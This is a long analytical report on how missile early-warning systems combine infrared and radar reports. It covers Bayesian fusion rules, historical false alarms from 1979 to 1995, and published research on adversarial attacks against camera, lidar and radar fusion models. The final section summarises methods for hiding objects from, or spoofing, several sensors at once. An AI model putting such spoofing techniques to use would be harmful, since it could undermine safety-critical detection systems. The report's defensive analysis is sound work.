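Suppose one event in a million is a real attack. At 6,500 events a month, that would mean an attack about every 13 years, so the assumed rate is, if anything, too high for peacetime strategic warning. A report from one illustrative sensor would then have a 0.1 percent chance of being true, compared with 0.05 percent under the OR rule and about 50 percent under the AND rule.

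If the AND rule caught every attack, the chance that an alarm is real would rise only from 49.5 to 50 percent, whereas halving the rule's false alarm rate would raise it to 66 percent. There are a million harmless events for each attack, so even a false alarm rate of one in a million produces about as many false alarms as real ones. The shared cause described above, which fools both sensors once in 100,000 events, would cut the chance that an alarm is real to 8 percent.

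This calculation also treats every false report as an accident. If each event also has a one-in-a-million chance of being a successful fake in both channels, a confirmed report is true only about a third of the time, and perfect sensors would raise that only to half. Against a capable spoofer, confidence in a report depends on whether a real attack is more plausible than a fake one, which sensor data can't determine.

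The thesis on sensor networks defines a total error rate, which adds false alarms and misses in proportion to how often each can occur. Because attacks are rare, a detector that never reports anything can score well on this measure. With one attack per million events, its total error rate would be exactly one in a million, slightly better than the AND rule's 1.02 in a million. Nobody would want a detector that misses every attack, so a sensible rule has to consider how much harm each kind of error does.

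### Giving each sensor the weight it deserves

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes-or-no reports from sensors of different quality. Each report counts according to how much it should shift the odds of an attack:

- A sensor that reports an attack adds log(*d* ÷ *f*).
- A sensor that reports no attack adds log((1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*)), which is negative for any useful sensor.

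The system reports an attack if the total reaches a threshold. The threshold is the logarithm of the product of two numbers, the odds against an attack before any reports arrive and the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss.

An alarm from one of the illustrative sensors adds 3 to the base-10 log odds of an attack, and a "no" subtracts 2. Intelligence in the crisis example adds about 0.5 if it points to an attack and subtracts about 0.8 if it doesn't. A sensor alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 and an intelligence warning by only 3, so equal votes give intelligence far too much influence.

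With the two sensors alone, the total is 6 if both report an attack, 1 if only one does and −4 if neither does. A threshold between 1 and 6 gives the AND rule, and one between −4 and 1 gives the OR rule. Viswanathan and Varshney note that the best rule for identical sensors always has this k-of-n form, and only the choice of *k* depends on the odds of an attack and the harm from each kind of error.

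This explains why theater and strategic warning can reasonably follow different rules. Suppose that in a regional missile war one event in five is a real attack, and that a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The odds against an attack are 4 to 1, the threshold is the logarithm of 0.4, or about −0.4, and the OR rule is best. That fits the tolerance for false reports that Hayes describes in theater warning. For strategic warning in peacetime, if the odds against an attack are a million to one and the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 6. Agreement between both sensors only just reaches that threshold, and it falls short if a false confirmation is the more harmful error.

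The Chair–Varshney rule is a useful standard, but a warning system could not adopt it as it stands. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) states that the rule requires the sensors' errors to be independent and their rates known. The rule is also optimal only for combining yes-or-no reports. A radar whose signal falls just short of its threshold reports the same "no" as one that detects nothing, and a system that combined the underlying scores could use the difference.

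The condition about known rates is especially hard to meet. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) points out that engineers can usually work out a sensor's false alarm rate from its threshold and the background noise, but its detection rate depends on the event it is supposed to detect. US operators can learn from thousands of harmless events a month and many test launches, but they have no data from a nuclear attack.

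An error in the assumed detection rate mainly affects how much a sensor's "no" counts as evidence. If the true detection rate is 0.9 instead of 0.99, the sensor's alarm is still worth about +3, but its "no" is worth −1 instead of −2. If an attacker has cut the rate to 0.1, its "no" is worth almost nothing. A commander who suspects a hiding attack should therefore take little comfort from an empty radar screen, but the attacker benefits if the commander doesn't suspect one and is reassured.

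The rule is even harder to apply when the sensors' errors are dependent. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it to this case, but only if the correlations among the sensors' decisions are known. Two sensors have one correlation for real attacks and another for harmless events. The first cannot be measured without attacks, and estimating the second depends on joint false alarms, which may occur less than once a year.

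### One sensor to start, two to be sure

In a real warning, the sensors don't all report at once. The radars can't detect the missile for the first few minutes, and a sensor should count as 0, not −2, until it could have detected the missile. With the illustrative sensors, a satellite alarm brings the total to 3. Once the missile should have risen above the radar's horizon, the total rises to 6 if the radar detects it and falls to 1 if it doesn't.

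The US conference system handles this by using both rules in sequence. A report from either sensor can open a missile display conference (the OR rule), which takes little more than officers' time. Telling the president that confidence is high normally requires reports from both (the AND rule). If an attacker hid missiles from the radars, a conference would still open for 99.1 percent of them, but only 9.9 percent would reach high confidence. If an attacker forced a satellite alarm, a conference would always open, but it would reach high confidence one time in 1,000.

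Historical figures suggest that the sequence filters well. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses annual counts that add up to 999 missile display conferences and six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983. But the filtering wasn't all due to a second sensor, since most display conferences ended after officers' routine checks.

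Requiring confirmation from both types of sensor leaves a leader less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues compare decision times with one type and with both, using estimates from a 1986 study by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. For an intercontinental missile fired at the United States, the best guess is 20.25 minutes with one type and 15.25 with both, with a range of 8 to 22.5 minutes for both. For a missile fired from a submarine, the best guess is 3.25 minutes with one type and effectively zero with both.

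A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) leaves the president even less time to decide: two to three minutes at best out of a 30-minute flight, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to launch US missiles. If that estimate is closer to the truth, the five-minute wait for radar is about twice as long as the time available for the decision it is meant to inform.

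Barrett and colleagues assume that both the United States and Russia would drop the second sensor in a crisis. This regains those five minutes, but in the illustrative example it also raises the false alarm rate about 2,000-fold, from one in a million to about one in 500.

More time also helps expose false alarms, because staff keep investigating while leaders deliberate. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, most likely with a mean of 3.5 minutes. The share of false alarms still unresolved after *w* minutes is then *e*^(−*w*/3.5), which is 40 percent after 3.25 minutes and 0.3 percent after 20.25 minutes. They acknowledge that they chose the exponential form more for modeling convenience than because of data, but the gap would still be large with a fairly different curve. When the apparent attack comes from a nearby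 submarine, there may be too little time either to wait for a second sensor or to find out what is wrong with the first. A president who insisted on confirmation would then have to give up launching before impact and rely on the forces that survive.

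## When both sensors fail together or only one can see the threat

The AND rule's very low false alarm rate depends on infrared and radar making separate mistakes, and the warning record is a rough test of whether they do. Hart and Goldwater listed four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Only one, the October 1979 alarm over a falling rocket body, followed an error by a single sensor. Two began with faults in NORAD's computers and communications while the sensors detected nothing unusual. The fourth came in March 1980, after the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise and one seemed to be heading for the United States.

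These four cases are a small and biased sample. If officers traced a false infrared reading to a cloud within a few minutes, the event ended as a missile display conference and isn't on this list. Still, the list suggests that a second sensor can't correct most of the errors that remain after officers have caught the easy ones.

### Faults behind the sensors

In November 1979 NORAD scheduled a test of new warning software at its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD planned to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system. On November 9 the simulation reached the live system, and screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack.

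Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of declassified memos to and within the White House, explain how officers discovered that an apparent missile attack was simulated. NORAD's staff could not tell at first. But some sensor data went to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers, and within a minute officers there noticed that it didn't match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites were working normally and showed no launches.

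Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that the staff had judged the attack warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alert, but the president was not aboard. Nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

The false data came from software under test, which "inexplicably" moved it to the regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Many accounts, including *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), incorrectly blame a training tape that someone loaded by mistake.

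The false alerts of June 1980 started even further from the sensors. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3 a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. At 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Its officers phoned NORAD, which had nothing on its own screens and no way of seeing what it was sending out, but bomber crews still started their engines.

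*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a declassified talking paper, recorded that no sensor had detected anything. The command posts also received different missile counts at different times, which was inconsistent with a single attack. On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced the whole incident, including the starting of bomber engines. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, Congress's auditor, counts the second alert as another threat assessment conference. But a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that staff kept the alert below that level, which agrees with Hart and Goldwater's count.

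Requiring infrared and radar to agree could not stop these false messages, because they entered the system after the point where NORAD combined the sensors' reports. Officers caught them by comparing data that arrived by two routes, but not every sensor had both. In 1980 the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four command posts, while the other radars reported only to NORAD. The Strategic Air Command could therefore check a false report of a submarine attack against both kinds of sensor. If the false messages showed land-based missiles, it could check them only against the satellites until it reached NORAD by phone.

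The comparison was also easy because the sensors happened to be detecting no launches at the time. The National Security Archive summarizes an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the computer fault. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Kuril Islands launches had come less than three months before the June alerts.

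Hart and Goldwater worried that a real attack might follow a burst of erroneous data. They noted "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everyone agreed that the data was false, and asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack at that moment. An adversary trying to hide an attack could use false data that convinced no one, as long as it kept the staff busy for a few minutes and made them doubt the next report.

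A **common-cause failure** is one fault or event that makes supposedly independent parts fail together. NORAD's system had many possible sources of such a failure. According to GAO, it consisted of 84 computers with over 10 million software instructions, and the computers in Cheyenne Mountain that handled warning data had no uninterruptible power supply. A power failure there could have cut NORAD off from both satellite and radar data, even though the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics.

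The repairs after 1980 mostly addressed the path that warning data travelled. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack-message format to test communication lines. It also opened a separate $16 million test facility so that nobody would test software on the live system again. The Strategic Air Command would now wait to prepare its bombers until NORAD had stated its confidence in the warning or data had arrived directly from the sensors.

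These were sensible repairs for faults that had already happened. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring. A year later, it reported that NORAD and the other main command posts processed the same data differently, so their assessments of a nuclear attack could disagree. Different processing makes it less likely that one bug misleads every command post, but in a real attack the disagreement would take time to resolve.

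The system in the 2011 instruction has more backups. Hayes describes two fixed ground sites that could process satellite data in parallel, and a contingency procedure for losing both. The system also sent each report by a fast route and by a slower one more likely to survive an attack, then deleted the second copy so that nobody counted a missile twice. But unless the software compares the copies before deleting one, the second can't reveal an error in the first.

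### Sunlight in 1983

The Soviet satellite alarm of September 26, 1983, is a much better case for adding a second sensor that relies on different physics. The Soviet Union had added infrared satellites to its warning system only that year. Shortly after midnight, in a bunker south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received reports that the United States had launched one missile, then four more.

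Forden and colleagues offer a likely explanation based on the positions of the sun and the satellite. The Soviet satellites looked at the US missile fields from the side, at the edge of the Earth's disk. From that angle, missiles soon rose high enough to stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from below had to pass through a great deal of air, which absorbs it at the wavelengths the satellites probably used. But the angle also delayed detection, because the air hid missiles for the first 10 kilometers or more of their climb.

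That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight like mirrors, with much less air above them than usual to absorb it. An arrangement meant to suppress reflected sunlight instead made it far brighter. As other clouds came into line, the satellite reported more launches. All five reports repeated the same error, so a rule that treated them as independent detections would have been badly wrong.

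Petrov judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the ground radars showed nothing out of the ordinary. But the radars would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. *False alarm, nuclear danger* gives the Soviet radars as much as 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, while *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994) gives about 10 minutes for radar warning of an intercontinental missile. The empty radar screens were therefore almost no evidence for at least the first quarter of an hour, and Petrov had to rely on judgment. Several layers of command above him would still have had to assess the alarm before anyone acted on it.

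### A real rocket in 1995

On January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars detected a large rocket but misidentified it as a Trident, the missile that US submarines carry. Forden and colleagues worked out why it resembled one.

The rocket's first two stages fell away before the radars could detect them. The third also burned out below the radar horizon, but its momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage climbed at about the speed and altitude of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the height where a Trident sheds its own.

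The missile caused alarm, even though it was alone and flying away from Russia, because it crossed the path that missiles from the main US fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there, high above the atmosphere, could have blinded the radars ahead of a larger attack.

Russia's satellites were watching the US missile fields and could show that no land-based missiles had taken off. They couldn't rule out other Trident launches from the Atlantic or Pacific. The satellites helped by showing that much of the supposed attack was missing, but they did not contradict the radars about the rocket itself. An infrared satellite covering the Norwegian coast would very likely have detected the launch and reinforced the false warning.

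Accounts of how dangerous this was differ widely. The 2000 article treated it as a false alarm that nearly triggered nuclear war, and President Yeltsin said at the time that he had used his nuclear briefcase. But Podvig, who co-wrote the article, judges the danger to have been lower in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He says standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. His later assessment is more convincing because it draws on how the Russian system works and on people who knew it, while much of the case for serious danger relies on Yeltsin's own account.

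In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND paper, Barrett (2016) points out that two-sensor confirmation does not filter out an event that looks like a genuine launch to both satellites and radars. His examples of possible causes include the spread of ballistic missiles to more countries and US plans to put conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles. Terrorists might also launch a rocket to provoke a war, although Barrett cites earlier work that judged this much less likely than other causes of false alarms. In calculations for the AND rule, a real rocket counts as a shared cause that sets off both sensors every time.

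Barrett's point also shows the limit of dual phenomenology against spoofing. Faking a plume for one sensor and an echo for the other would be very hard, but a real rocket produces both. Officers then have to judge its type, its target, whether other missiles are flying, and whether anyone gave notice of the launch. Giving notice takes little effort and can work well. Norway had notified Russia of the 1995 launch, but the message got lost in the bureaucracy. Norway gave notice again before launching another research rocket in January 1999, and the Russian missile force announced the same day that it had detected the rocket and found no threat, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

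### Threats that one sensor detects poorly or late

The infrared-and-radar pairing suits ballistic missiles, which burn brightly and then climb high. Other weapons weaken one half of the pair or both.

| Threat | Infrared satellites | Ground radars | What becomes of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Detect the boost phase | Detect it in midcourse | Takes several minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | Detect the booster, may lose the glider | Detect it late | Very late or absent |
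| Fractional orbital weapon | Detect a launch into orbit | May miss it until the last minutes | Early for the launch, late for the attack |
| Cruise missile | May detect nothing | Detect it only at close range | Usually absent |
| Any missile, after loss of satellites | Detect little or nothing | Unaffected if intact | Absent, with a later first warning |
| Any missile, after loss of radars | Unaffected if intact | Leave a gap | Absent within the gap |

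Much of this follows from the shape of the Earth. In a straight line, a radar on the ground can see an object at height *h* out to roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. That is about 1,950 kilometers for a missile 300 kilometers up and about 710 for a glider at 40 kilometers. If both travel at 5 kilometers a second, a radar at the target can see the missile six and a half minutes before it arrives, and the glider under two and a half. Radar beams bend slightly in the atmosphere, which adds a little to these distances and times.

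**Hypersonic gliders** ride into the upper atmosphere on a rocket and then fly unpowered at more than five times the speed of sound. *Orbital Vigilance* (Mitchell Institute, 2022) puts their typical altitude at 30 to 50 kilometers or lower, and argues that current US satellites can't detect or track a glider once it leaves its booster. "Can't" may be too strong, since the institute was making the case for more military spending in space and friction heats a fast glider considerably. But a glider is much dimmer than a rocket engine, and the satellites are very far away.

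A glider's launch still sets off an infrared alarm, because the booster is an ordinary rocket. If the software is designed for ballistic missiles, it will also check for a radar track some minutes later, and none will appear. In the scoring example for two sensors, an empty radar screen subtracted 2 from the evidence for an attack. For a glider it should subtract almost nothing, because the screen is empty whether or not the attack is real. A glider could therefore block confirmation without interfering with the sensors. Staff who knew only ballistic missiles would take the missing track as evidence against an attack, which could mislead a commander.

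Gliders also maneuver, so an early track is of little use for predicting the target. The space shuttle, which was in effect a hypersonic glider, could land up to 2,000 kilometers to the side of its orbital path, according to the institute.

Fractional orbital weapons leave orbit before completing a full circle of the Earth. A Soviet version, which could have arrived over the South Pole, gave up 30 percent of its payload to do this. The Space Review reports that even a weapon coming from the east or west might have evaded US radar until five minutes before impact, and that its deorbit engine would fire only three minutes before impact. Satellites would detect the launch long before that, but it would look like a spacecraft launch. US warning radars also track objects in orbit, so one might well detect the weapon on its way and log it as a satellite. Both sensors would then be working properly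 and giving consistent data, but neither would report an attack.

Cruise missiles fly through the atmosphere like aircraft and don't need a large rocket, so they give warning satellites much less heat to detect. A radar at ground level has a straight-line view of a missile flying at 100 meters only within about 36 kilometers, a distance the missile covers in about two and a half minutes at airliner speed. Aircraft and air defense radars may spot it sooner, but the satellites and ground radars used for strategic missile warning may both miss it entirely. In that case, a rule requiring both to agree would never confirm the attack.

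An attack could disable either the satellites or the radars. The Mitchell Institute warns that China and Russia are fielding weapons against satellites and that US warning satellites follow predictable orbits without defenses. If the satellites were lost, the radars could still detect an intercontinental missile attack, but the first warning would come much later. The satellites alone could still report a launch early but could not follow the missile after its engines stopped. Under a strict AND rule, losing either sensor makes confirmation impossible, which is why NORAD at one time treated an unexplained outage in a crisis as a possible sign of attack.

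War can disable a warning sensor even when nobody is planning a nuclear strike. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar station at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Neglect can also leave a country without working sensors. Forden and colleagues wrote that by 2000 Russia had lost its radar station in Latvia, and most of its satellites had failed or were drifting. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the satellites could do their job for no more than 17 hours a day. For at least seven hours a day, no confirmation rule could have made up for the missing sensor.

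Barrett's paper includes a similar scenario. A Russian radar is failing its reliability tests, and budget cuts have delayed a replacement satellite. The only satellite with a view of the northern United States detects flares near the missile fields, and moments later a piece of orbital debris destroys it. Operators have to decide whether the loss was bad luck or sabotage. Together, these events leave them with one ambiguous report and nothing to check it against, although none of the events is a failure of both sensors in the usual sense.

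### New satellites and new radars

The United States is adding both infrared sensors and radars, but the infrared additions help more against the new threats. The new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska is ground-based, like its predecessors, so low-flying weapons can still stay below its horizon.

The infrared satellites planned for medium orbit would be closer to their targets than the current ones. The light a sensor receives falls with the square of the distance, so a satellite at a third of the distance receives nine times as much from the same glider. There would also be more satellites, so losing one would do less harm.

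The last Defense Support Program satellites, retired in September 2026, were a different design from the Space-Based Infrared System. Without them, a design flaw in the newer sensors would affect nearly all of the infrared coverage until satellites of another design enter service. The gain in performance was surely worth more than the lost variety, but the loss makes it more important to know how far infrared satellites can check one another.

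### Two infrared views instead of radar

A second infrared view is a useful check even though it relies on the same physics as the first. The glare of 1983 depended on the exact alignment of the sun, the clouds and one satellite. The next year, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic, so that the US missile fields were always in view from two very different angles. At any moment, at least one of the two views would be free of reflections.

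Two satellites can locate a heat source in three dimensions by finding where their lines of sight cross. This helps distinguish missiles from other sources that really are hot. A burning gas well looks bright from every angle, so a second satellite will detect it too, but it stays on the ground while a missile climbs. A source that both satellites detect and that climbs is usually a real rocket, and radar would confirm that as well. The 1995 rocket would have passed all of these checks.

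The second satellite can watch the launch at the same time as the first, so confirmation doesn't have to wait several minutes for radar. For a hypersonic glider or a missile launched from a nearby submarine, this may be the only confirmation that arrives before a decision is due.

Stereo coverage by two infrared satellites is weak against errors that don't depend on the viewing angle. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one satellite raises a false alarm on one event in 1,000, and that nine out of ten of these come from glare or other effects of its position. A second satellite removes almost all of those but shares the rest, so the pair raises a false alarm on about one event in 10,000. Replacing the second satellite with a radar that has the same false alarm rate but independent errors would cut the pair's rate to one in a million.

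The shared errors would include most faults in common equipment. Two satellites of one design may have the same flaw in their detectors, and their data may pass through the same ground station and software. If a machine-learning filter has a blind spot for one kind of booster, it may reject the second satellite's image as well as the first's. A radar track processed by different software would at least give the system a different kind of data.

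Stereo coverage helps even less against an adversary who hides an attack by dimming the booster or shortening its burn. Both satellites then receive a weaker signal and lose it at the same moment, whereas a radar doesn't rely on the engine's emissions.

US practice fits this comparison, since the 2011 instruction relies on stereo coverage for theater warning but on infrared and radar together for strategic warning. A second infrared view substitutes well for radar against natural false alarms, but poorly against software faults or deliberate attempts to hide.

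Satellites that can follow the missile or glider itself would close part of that gap. They would still measure infrared, but from a different source and for much longer. A glint from a cloud can look like a launch for a few seconds, but not like an object crossing an ocean at several kilometers a second. To count as a separate check, these satellites would also need their own path to the command posts, because a second sensor would not have helped against the alarms of 1979 and 1980 if its reports had passed through the same faulty equipment.

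## Attacks on systems that fuse several sensor types

Infrared satellites and radars can rely on different physics and send their data over different lines, but they stop being separate checks once software combines their data. A **fused verdict** is a single output that a program computes from several sensors' data. Most research on attacking such programs concerns self-driving cars, which combine cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). In some experiments, one altered object fooled two sensors at once. In others, researchers disturbed a single sensor and the combined system failed, even though the other sensors' data was correct.

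### Three places to combine the data

The simplest design gives each sensor its own detector and combines only the detectors' results. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on driving systems, describes a typical procedure in which the software projects a lidar detection onto the camera image and accepts the pair if the two outlines overlap enough. Comparing an infrared launch report with a radar track works in much the same way. An error in one sensor's result does not affect the other's.

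In feature fusion, a separate neural network first turns each sensor's data into features, which are numbers that summarize the scene. A joint network then computes one answer from all of them. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) works through a small case in which a layer computes three fused features, each a weighted sum of the same two camera features and three lidar features. If an attacker shifts one camera feature by Δ, fused feature *i* shifts by *w*ᵢ × Δ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight it gives to that camera feature. Unless one of these weights is zero, all three fused features are wrong, although the lidar data is intact.

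Raw-data fusion combines the channels earlier still, for instance by attaching image information to each lidar point. Some versions use the camera to find objects and then examine only the lidar points in those directions, so if the camera software misses a pedestrian, the lidar points from that pedestrian are never examined. A warning system that used infrared detections to decide which radar returns to process would have the same weakness.

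| Design | What the software combines | Effect of an error in one channel | What an operator can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | Finished yes-or-no reports | Changes one report | Which sensor reported what |
| Feature fusion | Numbers extracted from each sensor's data | Can shift every fused feature | One score, hard to divide between sensors |
| Raw-data fusion | Measurements, before or during feature extraction | Can keep the software from using good data | One score, unless the system also stores and processes each channel alone |

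Engineers often call these designs late, middle and early fusion, but they use the terms loosely. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late fusion" for a model that joins the two sensors' features after separate networks have extracted them. A contractor's promise of late fusion therefore doesn't guarantee a separate decision from each sensor.

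Adding sensor scores together can let an attacker cause a false alarm by spoofing only one sensor. Suppose infrared and radar software each score an event from 0 to 10. One system reports an attack only if both scores are at least 5. Another adds the scores and reports an attack if the total is at least 10. A harmless event scores 2 in infrared and 1 on radar. If a spoofer raises the infrared score to 9.5, the total becomes 10.5 and the second system reports an attack, although the radar has detected almost nothing. The first system does not report an attack, because the radar score is still below 5.

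When an attacker tries to hide a real missile, fusing the sensor scores can work better than requiring both sensors to confirm. Suppose the missile scores 7 in infrared and 8 on radar, and the attacker dims it to 4 in infrared. The fused total is still 12, which is enough for detection, but the separate infrared verdict changes to no and confirmation fails. The fused system misses the missile only if the infrared score drops below 2. Even then, officers who could see the separate radar verdict would know that something was there.

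Neural networks often have no ceiling of 10 on their features, so one channel can outweigh another by much more than it does here.

### Disturbing one channel

Cheng and colleagues attacked six leading camera-lidar models through the camera, which they chose because it mattered less than the lidar. In one model, lidar alone scored 0.649 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and adding the camera raised this only to 0.679. A printed pattern attached to an object cut that model's detection score for the object from 0.712 to 0.168. Across all six models, the average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that counted as a detection. The attack left the lidar data untouched, so adding the camera had given the models a weakness that a lidar-only detector would not have had.

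A second kind of attack placed the pattern on the road instead of on an object, and its effect depended heavily on how the model fused its data. In the worst case, accuracy for the whole scene fell from 0.824 to 0.353, but only two of the six models lost much accuracy, and the other four hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues also photographed three real pedestrians and put the pictures into recorded driving data, where the pattern lowered the average detection score from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data came from the original recordings, so this was not a full test on a moving car.

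Two undisturbed channels do not necessarily protect a fusion model from an attack on a third. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave models three channels and disturbed one at a time. A model that combined video, motion and sound features correctly named the action in a kitchen video 30.2 percent of the time, but disturbing any one channel reduced that to zero. On a driving task, average precision for cars fell from 93.5 percent to between 1.6 and 14.3 percent, depending on which channel was disturbed.

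In the same study, averaging the outputs of three single-channel models did about as badly. Keeping the models separate is evidently not enough if the last step adds up their raw scores, because one extreme score can outweigh two sensible ones. Under a two-of-three vote, the disturbed model would have had only one vote, however extreme its score.

These results date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models might do better. The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the basic problem remains, and it also uses radar, which brings it closer to missile warning. The researchers tested two camera-radar models that detect objects and three that estimate distance, all on recorded driving scenes. They disturbed either the camera or the radar data with general effects, such as blur, that were not tailored to each model.

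Blurring the camera image reduced the object detectors' accuracy much more than disturbing the radar data did. Strong blur cut both detectors' accuracy by about a quarter, and even mild blur more than tripled one model's average distance error. Deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered the detectors' accuracy by less than 3 percent, and adding a few false points raised it slightly.

This is weak evidence of robustness against radar attacks. If a detector performs almost as well without most of its radar data, it is hardly using the radar to check the camera. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' design, since some models first look for objects in the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match. An attack tailored to the radar channel might also do more harm than the general disturbances they tested.

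A fused warning model could develop the same imbalance by accident. If infrared data were enough to classify almost every event in its training set, the model might learn to give radar little weight. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this. Engineers would have to feed the model contradictory data, such as a clear infrared plume without the radar track that should accompany it, and check whether the output changed.

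### One object, two sensors

Keeping detectors separate doesn't help if one change fools both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that changing an object's shape can do this, because shape affects both camera images and lidar returns. They altered the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car by a few centimeters and tested them against detectors from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. Both systems kept the camera and lidar detectors separate and combined their results by fixed rules.

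An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so it would defeat even an OR rule, which accepts a detection from either one. In simulated tests on 100 recorded road scenes per object, damage designed to fool the detectors succeeded 91 to 100 percent of the time. Random dents of similar size, which are closer to ordinary damage, succeeded only 8 percent of the time. In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none.

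The researchers also 3D-printed the cone at about one-seventh scale and placed it at 20 positions in front of a real camera and lidar. Both detectors missed it at 18 positions, while the system found a normal cone at 19. When the researchers swapped in an older lidar detector that they hadn't designed the cone for, the attack still worked at 17 positions. The best defense they tried, which smoothed the sensor data, reduced the attack's success rate in the simulated tests only to 66 percent.

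However, the attackers had full knowledge of the detectors, and the tests used models that are now old. Cao and colleagues also left open whether their method would work against systems that fuse sensor data with a neural network.

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the shape of patches to hide people from both visible-light and infrared cameras. The patches are cut from an insulating material that blocks body heat and looks different from clothing. In tests on 120 pairs of images, the visible-light and infrared detectors both missed the person in 73 percent of pairs with one detection model and 69 percent with another. The rate was 5 percent for patches in ordinary shapes, such as circles and squares.

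In real video, the attack's success rate was 73.5 percent from the front, 57 percent outdoors and 46.5 percent at an angle of 30 degrees, which is far too unreliable for a first strike. The search for a single patch could also require thousands of the detectors' confidence scores, because it used 30 candidate shapes and up to 200 rounds of improvement. A foreign military gets no such scores from a US warning system.

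Later attacks have targeted more sensors at once, as well as the way fusion software matches their data. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports a 2024 study in which a single object targeted camera, lidar and radar together. Cao and colleagues had suggested adding radar as a possible defense but warned that shape also affects radar echoes, and the 2024 study supports that warning. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on visible-infrared detectors that shifts the infrared evidence so that it no longer lines up with the visible object. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes an attack based on emissivity, which is how strongly a material gives off heat at a given temperature. The survey also lists a 2025 attack on the timing between channels.

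Matching matters in missile warning as well, because the software has to decide which radar track belongs to a launch that a satellite detected minutes earlier. If it matches them wrongly, it can treat one real missile as two separate events, each detected by only one sensor. This could happen without any interference if an attack is large or just messy.

Almost all of these experiments were hiding attacks, but Khan and colleagues simulated coordinated false signals to two sensors and produced a phantom object that the fused system accepted with high confidence. Accepting a phantom is a worse error than missing a real object for a country considering retaliation, and researchers have studied it less in fused systems. Only six of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' review attacked the fusion stage. Many others recommended fusion as a defense against attacks on one sensor, often without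 testing whether it worked.

### Checking the channels against each other

Yang and colleagues built a defense that detects a channel that is inconsistent with the others. An added network compares the features from all the channels and estimates the probability that each channel is disturbed, as well as the probability that none is. The system has one version of the fusion step that uses all the channels and several that each leave out a different one. The estimates determine how much weight each version gets, so a channel that contradicts the others loses most of its influence.

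On the driving task, the defense raised average precision for cars under attack to between 85 and 90 percent, even though the attacker knew the defense. It lowered precision on undisturbed data by only 1.6 to 3 points, depending on the type of object, and slightly improved ordinary accuracy on the other two tasks. The defense required retraining only the part of the model that combined the channels.

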